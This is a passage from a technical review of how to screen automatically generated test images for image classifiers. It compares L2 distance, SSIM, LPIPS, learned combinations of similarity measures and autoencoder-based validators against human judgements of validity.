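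A tester with real images could therefore use both comparisons. Comparing each source with its nearest real image could catch some smears that the classifier labels with high confidence, and the stricter limit could then restrict how far the search moves from that source. If the real images are labeled, the tester can also check whether the nearest one belongs to the intended class. This could expose a source that the generator drew as the wrong digit, but it would not settle the class of a digit halfway between a "5" and a "6".

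## L2 distance as a limit on change

L2 distance compares two images pixel by pixel. For images x and y with n pixel values each, it is

L2(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

A grey image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three, so n is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The raw distance tends to grow with the size of the image. Two related measures correct for this by dividing by n:

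mean squared error = L2² / n

root mean square difference = L2 / √n

A limit quoted only as "L2" could refer to any of the three, and they allow very different amounts of change.

### What a limit of 0.2 allows

Merabishvili and colleagues use an L2 limit of 0.2 without defining its scale. The table shows the typical (root mean square) change per pixel value that this limit permits if pixels run from 0 to 1. The changes are in grey levels, with 255 steps from black to white.

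| Meaning of 0.2 | 28 × 28 grey image | 32 × 32 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw L2 distance | 1.8 levels | 0.9 levels |
| Root mean square difference | 51 levels | 51 levels |
| Mean squared error | 114 levels | 114 levels |

If 0.2 is a raw distance, changing one pixel by 51 levels reaches the limit. If it is a root mean square, 4% of the pixel values can go from black to white, which is 31 pixels of an MNIST digit. If it is a mean squared error, 156 pixels can change that much. The idealised "1" used above to illustrate SSIM has 60 white pixels, so under a mean squared error limit a program could erase it completely and the blank image would pass.

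The amount of change an L2 limit allows also depends on the pixel range. With pixels from 0 to 255, changing a single value by one level gives a raw distance of 1, so a raw limit of 0.2 would reject every image that differs from its source. With pixels from −1 to 1, every distance is twice what it would be with pixels from 0 to 1, so the same limit allows half as much change.

If the limit of 0.2 is a raw L2 distance, people may not see the changes it permits. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, estimate that differences between photographs become visible at a root mean square of about 0.020, or 5 grey levels. A raw distance of 0.2 corresponds to a root mean square well below that threshold for both image sizes, while a root mean square of 0.2 is about ten times the threshold.

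Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 boundary pairs in every setting, which would be surprising if the generator had to change the classifier's prediction of a digit within 1.8 grey levels. A normalised or relative limit seems more likely, though this is only an inference from the results.

### A cap on total change

L2 distance is simple and takes little computation. It needs no window, constants or trained network, and two programs with the same pixel range and scaling will give the same number, while SSIM programs with different defaults can give different ones.

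Under a raw limit, no single pixel value can change by more than the limit itself. Raw distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if a truncated source is within 0.2 of the baseline and the blended image is within 0.2 of the truncated source, the blended image is within 0.4 of the baseline. A tester can therefore limit the total change even when the search compares each image only with the one before it.

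However, the cap limits only the total change, regardless of where it occurs. Raising all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.05 gives a distance of 1.4, about the same as turning two pixels from black to white. Turning twenty black pixels white gives the same distance whether they are scattered over the background or joined in a stroke, although the stroke is far more likely to turn one digit into another.

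### Large distances with an unchanged label

Moving an object slightly can produce a large L2 distance. When the idealised "1", which is 20 pixels high, moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black. The raw distance is 6.3 and the root mean square is 0.23, so the image fails under either reading. An image can also fail under the raw reading after a small change in brightness, since adding two grey levels to every pixel of an MNIST image gives a distance of 0.22.

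*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from earlier research, 32-by-32-pixel pictures of a dog and a horse. After a slight shift or rotation, the pictures still looked much the same to people, but a classifier labelled the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. The raw L2 distances from the originals were at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.43. That is a root mean square difference of at least 0.29, so a limit of 0.2 would have discarded two valid images that exposed real errors.

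### Small distances with a changed label

Real digits of different classes can be closer together than a digit and its shifted copy. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lists some of the closest pairs of MNIST images from different classes. The list leaves out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. A "7" and a "9" were only 3.21 apart in raw L2 distance, and a "3" and a "7" were 4.86 apart. Some noisy copies of a digit were further from the original than a digit of another class.

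The following changes to a 28 by 28 image show the problem:

| Change | Raw L2 | Root mean square | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap of 2 × 2 pixels in a "5" | 2.0 | 0.07 | Can make it a "6" |
| Brightening every pixel by 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.10 | None |
| Replacing Goodfellow's "7" with the "9" | 3.2 | 0.11 | Changes it |
| Turning 20 pixels from black to white | 4.5 | 0.16 | Can change it |
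| Moving the idealised "1" by one pixel | 6.3 | 0.23 | None |
| Moving the idealised "1" by three pixels | 11.0 | 0.39 | None |

No single limit sorts these changes correctly. A limit high enough to accept the "1" shifted by one pixel would also accept the "9" as a small alteration of the "7", and one low enough to reject the filled gap would also reject the change in brightness.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how little a digit must change before people read it differently. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a "3" into a "5". Their program made such images from 100 random MNIST test digits as follows:

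1. Take the training images of all other digits and make rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies.
2. Find the copy that differs from the test digit in the fewest pixels.
3. Group the differing pixels into clusters, and try changing only some of the clusters.
4. Use a generative model to choose the result that looks most like a real digit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. This happened for 55 of the 100 images. For another 34, at least 70% of the labels still matched the original digit.

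The successful images differed from their originals in a median of 25 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues limited the number of changed pixels, which indirectly limits the L2 distance. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the squared L2 distance cannot exceed the number of changed pixels. With 25 changed pixels, the root mean square change is at most 0.18. At least half of the images that people read as a new digit would therefore pass a root mean square limit of 0.2.

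Limiting the change to each pixel did not solve the problem either. When no pixel could change by more than 0.4, the program altered the label 37% of the time. When one of the researchers made the changes by hand within the same limit, people saw a new digit in 88% of the images.

The study also shows how such images distort a test result. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep its correct prediction on at least 87% of the MNIST test images when no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On the program's 100 images within that limit, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. A tester who assumed that small changes preserve the label would have counted many wrong answers as correct.

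Two years earlier, Sharif and colleagues had similarly found that people's ability to recognize an altered digit depended on which pixels changed. One of them edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. People gave these images their original label only 3% of the time, compared with 95% for unedited digits. An automated attack changed slightly more pixels, 4.9%, but people still labeled 97% of those images correctly.

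Both studies looked for changes that would mislead people, so their percentages don't estimate how often a test generator alters a label by accident. But style mixing blends features of a rival class into the source image, and a small change toward that class is more likely to alter the label than random noise of the same size.

The same problem occurs with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry. The raw L2 distances were 19 and 22, and random noise with the same distances was imperceptible. If the photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, the root-mean-square changes were only 0.05 and 0.06. Replacing an object that fills a small part of the picture doesn't change the average much.

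They also prove that this difficulty extends beyond L2. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer than any image with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could correctly label any new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

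A screen only has to reject changes that alter the label. Source images differ in how much they can change before the label does, so a fixed L2 limit rejects all label-changing alterations only if it is below the smallest one for any source. A limit that low would also reject every harmless change above it, while a higher limit would accept some images whose labels have changed.

### What L2 adds to SSIM

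L2 distance and SSIM are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Take a window in which both images have the same mean brightness, so that SSIM's luminance factor is 1. What remains can be rearranged as

1 − SSIM = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

The numerator is the variance of the difference between the two patches. Because their means are equal, it is also their mean squared error. This gives

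SSIM = 1 − mean squared error / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

Both criteria therefore measure squared error, but SSIM divides it by the local contrast. The faint noise in the earlier example thus lowered SSIM sharply on a black patch but hardly at all on one with strong contrast, while it added the same amount to the L2 distance in both places.

*Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* (2020) makes a similar simplification and treats the result as a squared, normalised distance. *Understanding SSIM* describes an earlier comparison of mean squared error with a version of SSIM without its constants, using the same windows for both. R² ranged from 0.93 to 1.0, where 1 is a perfect fit.

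The identity also shows when an L2 limit is redundant. For pixels from 0 to 1, the variance of a patch is at most 0.25, so the denominator cannot be much more than 0.5. If the average SSIM is at least 0.95, the average mean squared error in the windows is then at most about 0.025, which is a root mean square error of 0.16. A root mean square limit of 0.2 therefore rejects no image that passes the SSIM threshold, assuming equal local means and ignoring that fewer windows cover the pixels near the border.

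The main exception is a change in local brightness. Dimming a plain white area from 1 to 0.75 gives an SSIM of 0.96, which passes, and a root mean square difference of 0.25, which fails. Yet a slightly greyer sky behind an aeroplane doesn't make the image invalid. If the 2026 limit is a root mean square, the images that L2 removes after SSIM are therefore probably mostly valid.

If 0.2 is a raw distance, the L2 limit adds much more to the SSIM check. Filling a 2 by 2 gap to turn a "5" into a "6" can leave SSIM above 0.95, but the raw distance is 2, ten times the limit. SSIM would still reject some images that L2 accepts, so the two criteria would complement each other. For example, raising a black background by one grey level gives a raw distance of at most 0.11 but can lower the SSIM of a digit image to 0.90, although rejecting that image would be a mistake.

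Sharif and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the two measures can differ in practice. They took 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and altered each one to a raw L2 distance of exactly 6, a root mean square of 0.11. One set of alterations started from an image with high SSIM to the original and the other from an image with low SSIM. The search then adjusted both sets to mislead a classifier. Ninety-nine people, divided into three groups, chose among the ten labels:

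| Pictures | Correct labels | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 4.31 |
| L2 of 6, high-SSIM start | 89% | 4.37 |
| L2 of 6, low-SSIM start | 57% | 2.97 |

L2 distance did not distinguish the last two sets, although people could recognise far fewer of the pictures in one of them. SSIM can therefore add information when L2 distance is fixed. The experiment did not hold SSIM constant and vary L2, so it does not show whether L2 adds information to SSIM.

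SSIM also has counterexamples. Sharif and colleagues show two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, while a noisy copy of one of them scores only 0.77. Two portraits with different faces score 0.95, which is the limit in the four-criterion screen.

### Learned perceptual distances

One alternative is LPIPS, which compares features instead of pixels. It passes both images through a network trained on ImageNet and subtracts their features at several layers. It then squares the differences, averages them over the image and adds them up using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. The result is still a kind of squared distance, but between detected patterns such as edges and textures. Merabishvili and colleagues already calculate LPIPS to measure variety, so adding it to a screen would take little extra programming.

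Features should make a distance less dependent on exact pixel values, but LPIPS remains sensitive to movement. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared six image measures with human vision. Five people made 1,500 choices between an original photograph and an altered copy, trying to pick out the copy. The researchers took the point at which people were right 75% of the time as the threshold of visibility, and converted it to the scale of each measure. They then rotated images until each measure reached its threshold:

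| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 2° | 1.1° | 0.19° |
| SSIM | 2.9° | 1.5° | 0.15° |
| LPIPS | 3.7° | 1.4° | 0.15° |

In a separate test with ImageNet photographs, people noticed a rotation at about 3.6°. LPIPS came close to matching people on MNIST, but on ImageNet it reacted to rotations far too small for people to see, as did the two older measures. None of the six measures matched people on all the changes tested, which also included shifts, enlargement and coloured lighting. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) also finds LPIPS sensitive to tiny misalignments and proposes a version that is more resistant to them.

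These experiments concern visible differences, whereas a screen has to detect lost or changed labels. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing 13 measures with human decisions about whether an altered image was valid. One dataset has 6,493 pairs of power-grid photographs, with rain, fog or snow added by a diffusion model. The other has 1,574 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, altered by brightness or contrast changes, added frost, or JPEG compression. The table gives the correlation with validity for four of the measures. The correlation should be negative for a useful distance and positive for a useful similarity score.

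| Measure | Power-grid photographs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Learned perceptual loss | −0.58 | −0.28 |

The first row understates how useful squared error was on the power-grid photographs. Peak signal-to-noise ratio is the logarithm of a constant divided by the mean squared error, so it ranks the pairs in the opposite order, and a threshold on either measure could give the same decisions. The ratio has a stronger correlation because the correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the logarithm changes the spacing of the values. On CIFAR-10, both correlations are close to zero, which is plausible because a change in brightness can produce a large error without hiding the object.

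The learned perceptual loss also compares features from a trained network, though it is not LPIPS. Its correlation of −0.28 on CIFAR-10 was the strongest of all 13 measures, but still weak. Cosine similarity, which also compares network features, had a correlation of 0.78 on the power-grid photographs but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. So a learned measure that works well on one dataset may be almost useless on another.

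LPIPS is particularly doubtful for small grey digits because its network was trained on much larger colour photographs. The version based on VGG, a common image classifier, halves the image's width four times before the last layer it compares, which shrinks a 28-pixel digit to a single position unless the program enlarges it first.

The result about aligned distances applies to any measure of similarity between images, including LPIPS. If LPIPS distances were always smaller between images with the same label than between images with different labels, LPIPS could replace the classifier under test.

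## Setting thresholds and combining the criteria

To judge a threshold, a tester needs to know how many invalid images it accepts and how many valid ones it rejects. Merabishvili and colleagues give neither figure for their thresholds of 0.95 on SSIM and 0.2 on L2 distance. A tester can estimate both figures by having people label a sample of generated images as valid or invalid, then applying different thresholds to that sample. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose DiffGAN's SSIM threshold from such a sample but did not report how many valid images it rejected.

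### Choosing a threshold from labelled images

The sample should be a random draw from the generator's output before any screening. If people label only images that have already passed a screen, nobody learns how many valid images the screen rejected. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the score of every image in the sample.
2. At each candidate threshold, count the false acceptances and false rejections.
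3. Plot the two error rates against each other.
4. Decide how much each kind of error costs and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.
5. Count the errors again on labelled images that played no part in the choice.

Suppose the sample contains 120 valid and 80 invalid images, and a higher score is better. With made-up counts, the result might look like this:

| Threshold | Valid images rejected | Invalid images accepted | Total errors | Cost if a false acceptance counts three times | Cost if a false rejection counts three times |
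|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 56 | 60 | 172 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 130 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 46 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 78 | 4 | 82 | 90 | 238 |

If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, 0.7 is the best choice. If developers investigate every failure at length, 0.8 may be better because each invalid image wastes a lot of their time. If someone will glance at each accepted image anyway, the tester would prefer 0.5, because a false acceptance takes only a few seconds to dismiss, while a false rejection may hide a real fault.

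A tester who cannot quantify the harm from each kind of error can cap one of the error rates instead. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) suggests setting the threshold by the highest false-alarm rate acceptable for the application. Its score estimates how far an input can change before the classifier's prediction changes. A boundary test could not use that score, which rejects images near the boundary, but the rule for choosing the threshold works with any score.

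The final count on fresh images is necessary because the threshold that performs best on a sample does so partly by chance and will usually do a little worse on new images. In *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs*, Ghobari (2024) used 20% of the labelled images to select measures, another 20% to select a classifier and the remaining 60% to test the result.

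Small samples also give imprecise error rates. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 accepts 24 of the 80 invalid images, or 30%, but the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 800 invalid images, it would be about 3 points. Even if a threshold accepted none of the 80, the true rate could be almost 4%. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) derives how much human-labelled data a threshold needs to guarantee the quality of a program's labels, and warns that the amount can be large.

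### How the share of valid images changes the result

At a threshold of 0.7, the screen in the example passes 80% of valid images and 30% of invalid ones. The table shows what it does to two batches of 1,000 images:

| | 600 of 1,000 images valid | 200 of 1,000 images valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid images accepted | 480 | 160 |
| Invalid images accepted | 120 | 240 |
| Valid images rejected | 120 | 40 |
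| Invalid share of accepted images | 20% | 60% |

In the better batch, one accepted image in five is invalid. In the worse batch it is three in five, although the screen makes each kind of error at the same rate as before. If v is the share of valid images in the batch, t the share of valid images that pass and f the share of invalid images that pass, then

invalid share of accepted images = (1 − v)f / (vt + (1 − v)f)

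The best threshold also depends on the batch. With only 200 valid images, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts total errors from 280 to 170. At 0.9, the screen accepts 70 valid and 40 invalid images, so more than a third of the accepted images are still invalid.

Rejecting the entire batch would cause only 200 errors, so the total number of errors means little when most images are invalid. The same problem affects one of the results in Ghobari's thesis. The best classifiers for sorting its CIFAR-10 pairs were right 84% to 86% of the time, but only 16.4% of the pairs count as valid, so rejecting every pair would have been right about 84% of the time.

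The share of valid images can differ between groups of images in the same test. In the human study for *DILLEMA*, 99.7% of the randomly chosen images kept their label, but among images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, people considered only 82.7% valid. Testers mostly look at misclassified images, since those are the apparent failures. A tester who estimates the share of invalid images from a random sample will therefore underestimate it among the misclassified ones, and should have people label some of those as well.

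### Why one limit rarely suits every dataset

Merabishvili and colleagues used the same SSIM and L2 limits on all three datasets. Across the eight settings for each dataset, people accepted 124 of 200 images for MNIST, 193 of 200 for Fashion MNIST and 119 of 200 for CIFAR-10. The generators may also have differed in the share of valid images they produced before screening, so the limits may not explain the gap. Still, a tester who copies the limits cannot expect the same quality on another dataset.

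Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, give more direct evidence by measuring how much change people tolerate. They wanted to set a fair requirement for classifiers, that a change which does not affect people's decisions should not affect the classifier's either. They ran experiments with about 2,000 people to find the limit of such changes.

The researchers altered photographs from ImageNet in eight ways, including blur, frost and JPEG compression, and used four of the eight on CIFAR-10. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each alteration and collected five answers per image, 80,000 in total.

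They measured the amount of change with visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information in the original image survives in the altered one:

visual change = 1 − VIF

They set the visual change to 0 if the alteration was invisible or improved the image. They then grouped the pairs by visual change and used a statistical test to find the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. These are the limits for the four changes that both datasets share:

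| Change | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

A compressed image with a visual change of 0.8 is well within the limit for ImageNet but well outside it for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller and already look blurry. Limits also vary within a dataset. On ImageNet they range from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for blur, so even a measure fitted to human vision needs a separate limit for each kind of change.

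Hu and colleagues conclude that a threshold can be reused for new images from the same source but not for images from a different one. To support reuse within a source, they compared the results from two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images, with the results from the full set. Some agreement was inevitable because the full set includes both subsets, which weakens this evidence.

They also estimated a second limit, at which people stop giving the altered image the same answer as the original. For contrast on ImageNet, this limit was 0.28, far below the accuracy limit of 0.77, but on CIFAR-10 it was 0.86, above the accuracy limit of 0.63. This reversal suggests that individual limits are uncertain, and a tester would be unwise to rely on the second decimal place.

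The choice of limit can affect which classifier looks best. Of seven CIFAR-10 classifiers tested, RLAT had the highest accuracy on the compressed images of an existing benchmark, but it came fifth when Hu and colleagues ranked the seven by accuracy lost within the human limit. They attribute such differences to the benchmark's emphasis on mild changes.

The car question has a serious drawback for screening, because people's accuracy can stay high after the object has disappeared. If a photograph of a cat becomes an unrecognisable grey blur, "not a car" is still correct. The short viewing time lowers accuracy, since people might recognise an image after a longer look. A tester setting a validity limit should let people name the class or mark the image as unrecognisable, and give them enough time.

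Human experiments for every dataset and every kind of change would be expensive. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 14 kinds of image corruption in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They found that some of these corruptions affect people similarly, so a tester may be able to use the same human data for several of them.

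### Requiring every criterion at once

The simplest way to combine criteria is to reject any image that fails one of them. The four-criterion screen does this, and *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) applies the same rule to generated characters. It excludes near-copies of training images, defective images, images with too many characters, and duplicates. Each dataset has its own defect threshold, and a person reviews flagged images to reduce false alarms. The paper uses SSIM in the opposite way from the four-criterion screen, marking one of two generated images as a duplicate when the score between them is very high.

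Adding a condition never increases the number of accepted images, so false acceptances fall or stay the same, and false rejections rise or stay the same. How much they change depends on whether the criteria fail on the same images.

Suppose four criteria each pass 90% of valid and 50% of invalid images, and 600 of 1,000 images are valid:

| Relation between the criteria | Valid images that pass | Invalid images that pass | Invalid share of accepted images |
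|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 394 | 25 | 6% |
| Two pairs, identical within each pair | 486 | 100 | 17% |
| All identical | 540 | 200 | 27% |

"Independent" here means that an image's result on one criterion gives no information about its result on another, both among the valid images and among the invalid ones. Four independent criteria remove nearly all the invalid images, but also a third of the valid ones. Four identical criteria remove only the images that one of them would remove alone.

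The four criteria in the 2026 screen are probably closer to two pairs of overlapping checks. Confidence and margin both come from the same class probabilities, so one can make the other redundant. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, while L2 distance is based on squared pixel differences, but the two can also overlap. On the power-grid photographs in Ghobari's thesis, SSIM had a correlation of 0.74 with peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the mean squared error. The comparison is loose because the classifier criteria apply to the source image and the similarity criteria to the altered one, but a tester should not treat passing all four as four independent pieces of evidence that an image is valid.

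Choosing each threshold separately can make the combined screen stricter than intended. To keep 95% of valid images with four independent criteria, each criterion must pass 98.7% of them. The tester should therefore count errors for the whole screen on the labelled sample, then repeat the count with each criterion left out. The tester can drop a criterion if removing it changes hardly any decisions.

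This kind of screen also cannot weigh one criterion against another. An image with an SSIM of 0.94 fails a minimum of 0.95 however well it does on the other criteria. A model trained on labelled images to combine the scores can be more flexible.

### Learning the combination from human labels

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to decide whether an altered image is a valid version of its original. The classifier's only inputs are 13 measures that compare the two images, including SSIM, mean squared error and VIF.

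The method, called HiL-TV, uses active learning, in which a program asks people to label further examples as it learns:

1. People label part of the dataset, and the program trains the classifier on it.
2. The classifier labels the remaining pairs, and the program accepts every label whose confidence reaches a minimum, such as 0.95.
3. If pairs remain, people label a random batch of them.
4. The program retrains the classifier on all the labels so far, including its own, and returns to the second step until no pairs remain.

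People therefore spend their time on the pairs for which the validity classifier has low confidence. This classifier is separate from the one under test, so using its confidence does not favour images that the classifier under test classifies easily.

The industrial dataset, the power-grid photographs mentioned above, came from SmartInside AI, whose software detects defects in power-grid equipment. The company had 847 originals from South Korea and wanted to know how well its software would work in Canadian weather, so it made nine versions of each, with three kinds of weather at three strengths. Two trained labellers looked for lost parts, distortion and invented objects, and Ghobari and colleagues discarded the pairs on which the labellers disagreed. Company experts then checked the rest for changed defects, so a cracked insulator in the original, for example, had to appear in the altered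 version too. In the end, 54.2% of the pairs were valid.

The public dataset consists of CIFAR-10 image pairs from Hu and colleagues' experiment. A pair counts as valid if people gave the same answer, "car" or "not car", to both images. By this rule, 80.7% of the pairs were valid, but these may include unrecognisable pictures of animals that people correctly called "not car".

Ghobari and colleagues tried 720 configurations on each dataset. The first two columns of figures in the table are their best results at two levels of accuracy. The other two columns follow from their definition of accuracy, which covers the whole dataset and counts every human label as correct.

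| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy if the program simply called the rest valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% | 95% | 63% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43.0% | 98% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% | 92% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 94% | 97% |

The last column assumes that people label a random selection. The method saves a great deal of work on the power-grid photographs but much less on CIFAR-10, where reaching 99% accuracy means labelling more than four-fifths of the pairs by hand. The company was willing to label at most 40% of a dataset for 96% accuracy, and at most 60% for 99%. The method met both targets on the power-grid photographs and neither on CIFAR-10.

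The power-grid results may also be somewhat optimistic. The researchers discarded the pairs on which the labellers disagreed, which removed some of the hardest cases. They also split the pairs at random, so different versions of the same photograph could end up in both the training and test sets. A tester with several images from each seed can avoid this by keeping them in the same set.

### Gains over a single measure

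Ghobari and colleagues compared HiL-TV with two validators that each apply one threshold to one measure. One uses VIF, following Hu and colleagues, and the other uses an autoencoder's error, following Riccio and Tonella. For each validator, Ghobari and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the labelled images. All the methods could use human labels for 25%, 50% or 75% of the dataset, and they repeated every comparison 20 times with different random selections.

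HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97%. The abstract reports an improvement of at least 12.9% over the single-measure validators, of which 5.4% comes from using several measures and 7.5% from active learning. However, the results section gives 5.4% as the gain in precision, the share of accepted pairs that are valid. The gain in accuracy from using several measures was 4.6% over VIF, which would bring the total to 12.1%. The gain over the autoencoder was 15%, but the researchers suspect that the autoencoder did badly because they had not adapted its design to the power-grid photographs.

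With active learning, people label the uncertain pairs and the classifier judges the easier ones that remain, whereas the methods without active learning have to judge a random remainder. The gain from active learning may therefore overstate how much better the classifier became at judging images. This matters if the tester plans to use the trained classifier on a new batch without further human help, but not if they only want a correctly labelled batch.

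The most useful measures differed between datasets, as the correlations given earlier for SSIM and cosine similarity show. VIF's correlation with validity also varied, from 0.70 on the power-grid photographs to only 0.15 on CIFAR-10. The learned perceptual loss, VIF and SSIM were still among the best five measures on both datasets. Ghobari and colleagues point out that setting a threshold for even one measure requires labelled images from each dataset, so using several measures requires no more labels.

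Ghobari's thesis shows that these measures overlap. On the power-grid photographs, cosine similarity and VIF had a correlation of 0.93, so Ghobari dropped VIF. The most accurate classifier used three of the four remaining measures, leaving out SSIM. It was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the best classifier that used all four. SSIM was informative by itself but added little once the other measures were available.

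Correlations across a whole dataset can overstate this kind of overlap. Two measures that both separate valid from invalid images will correlate for that reason alone, even if they misclassify different images. A tester should calculate the correlation separately for valid and invalid images to find out whether a second measure would catch the first one's errors.

The choice of measures also depends on the labels. The thesis used a smaller version of the CIFAR-10 data in which only 16.4% of pairs were valid, compared with 80.7% in the later study. Cosine similarity was one of the two best measures in the thesis, with a correlation of 0.21, but had almost no correlation with validity in the later study. Before adopting measures from published work, a tester should check what the labellers had to decide.

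All the originals in these datasets were real photographs, so the learned classifier only had to judge whether a change had spoiled a good image. Mimicry also generates the source image. If people label these pairs only by whether the two images match, the classifier will learn to accept pairs of matching but unrecognizable images. The labelers would have to label the source separately or judge the altered image on its own.

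## How closely automatic validators match human judgement

Several research groups have compared automatic validators with human judgement, but the validators they tested are more elaborate than confidence, margin, SSIM and L2 distance. No comparable trial of those four criteria seems to have been published. The closest is *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, which covers SSIM and mean squared error but not confidence or margin. The results for the more elaborate validators show how hard the task is, but they do not give the error rates of a screen based on the four criteria.

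### How the validators decide

DAIV and SelfOracle both use a variational autoencoder trained only on the classifier's training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

Dola and colleagues sorted their generated tests with DAIV, whose autoencoder returns a mean and a variance for each pixel instead of a single value. From these, DAIV calculates a fidelity score, which falls as the rebuilt image becomes less accurate or more uncertain. It rejects images that score below a threshold, which is set to give the highest F-measure when separating real images from unrelated ones.

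The threshold therefore depends on the choice of unrelated images. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella used celebrity faces. The autoencoder rebuilt many of the faces well because they share simple features with other photographs. As a result, the two sets of scores overlapped and no threshold separated them properly.

SelfOracle, originally a monitor for self-driving cars, needs no unrelated images:

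1. Train an ordinary autoencoder and measure its reconstruction error, E, on the training images.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve for positive values, to those errors.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, a, and find the threshold t for which P(E > t) = a.
4. Reject every generated image with an error above t.

Riccio and Tonella set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%. If the curve fits well, SelfOracle then rejects about 6 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. This rule limits the rejection of familiar images, but it uses no invalid images, so the tester cannot tell from it how many invalid images will pass.

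DeepSVDD measures a distance between features. A network φ turns an image x into a list of features, and training pulls the features of real images towards a centre, c. The validator then encloses them in a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere in many dimensions, with radius r. An image passes if

‖φ(x) − c‖ ≤ r

DeepSVDD's standard setting lets up to 10% of the training images lie outside the hypersphere, so it can reject far more real images than SelfOracle does at 0.01%. A single hypersphere suits data that forms one cluster, but photographs of a thousand kinds of object form many, and a hypersphere large enough to hold them all will also include the gaps between them.

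Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), take a different approach and train a network on images that people have already labelled valid or invalid:

1. Take VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replace its output layer with one that returns "valid" or "invalid".
2. Use 70% of the labelled images for training and 30% for testing, with the same mix of generators and of valid and invalid images in both parts.
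3. If the training part has too few valid or invalid images from a generator, add slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies. Keep a copy only if the classifier under test mislabels it.
4. Train the new layers and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The last type of validator is a multimodal language model, which accepts both text and images. The tester writes a definition of validity for the dataset, gives it to the model with the image, and asks whether the image is valid. A program then converts the answer into "valid" or "invalid". This method needs no labelled training images.

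### What lies behind 78% accuracy

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with human labels on images from five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations. Feature Perturbations changes values inside the first layers of a generative model. They compared only images on which both human assessors agreed.

The study reports an average accuracy of 78%, where accuracy is the share of images on which the validator agrees with people. Adding up its counts for the separate generators gives a less favourable picture:

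| Dataset and validator | Valid, accepted | Valid, rejected | Invalid, accepted | Invalid, rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DAIV | 321 | 138 | 19 | 0 | 67% | 96% |
| MNIST, SelfOracle | 399 | 60 | 19 | 0 | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN, DAIV | 218 | 78 | 30 | 40 | 70% | 81% |
| SVHN, SelfOracle | 249 | 47 | 41 | 29 | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet, both | 64 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 91% | 91% |

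The study itself gives 87% for ImageNet because it averages the generators without weighting them by their number of images.

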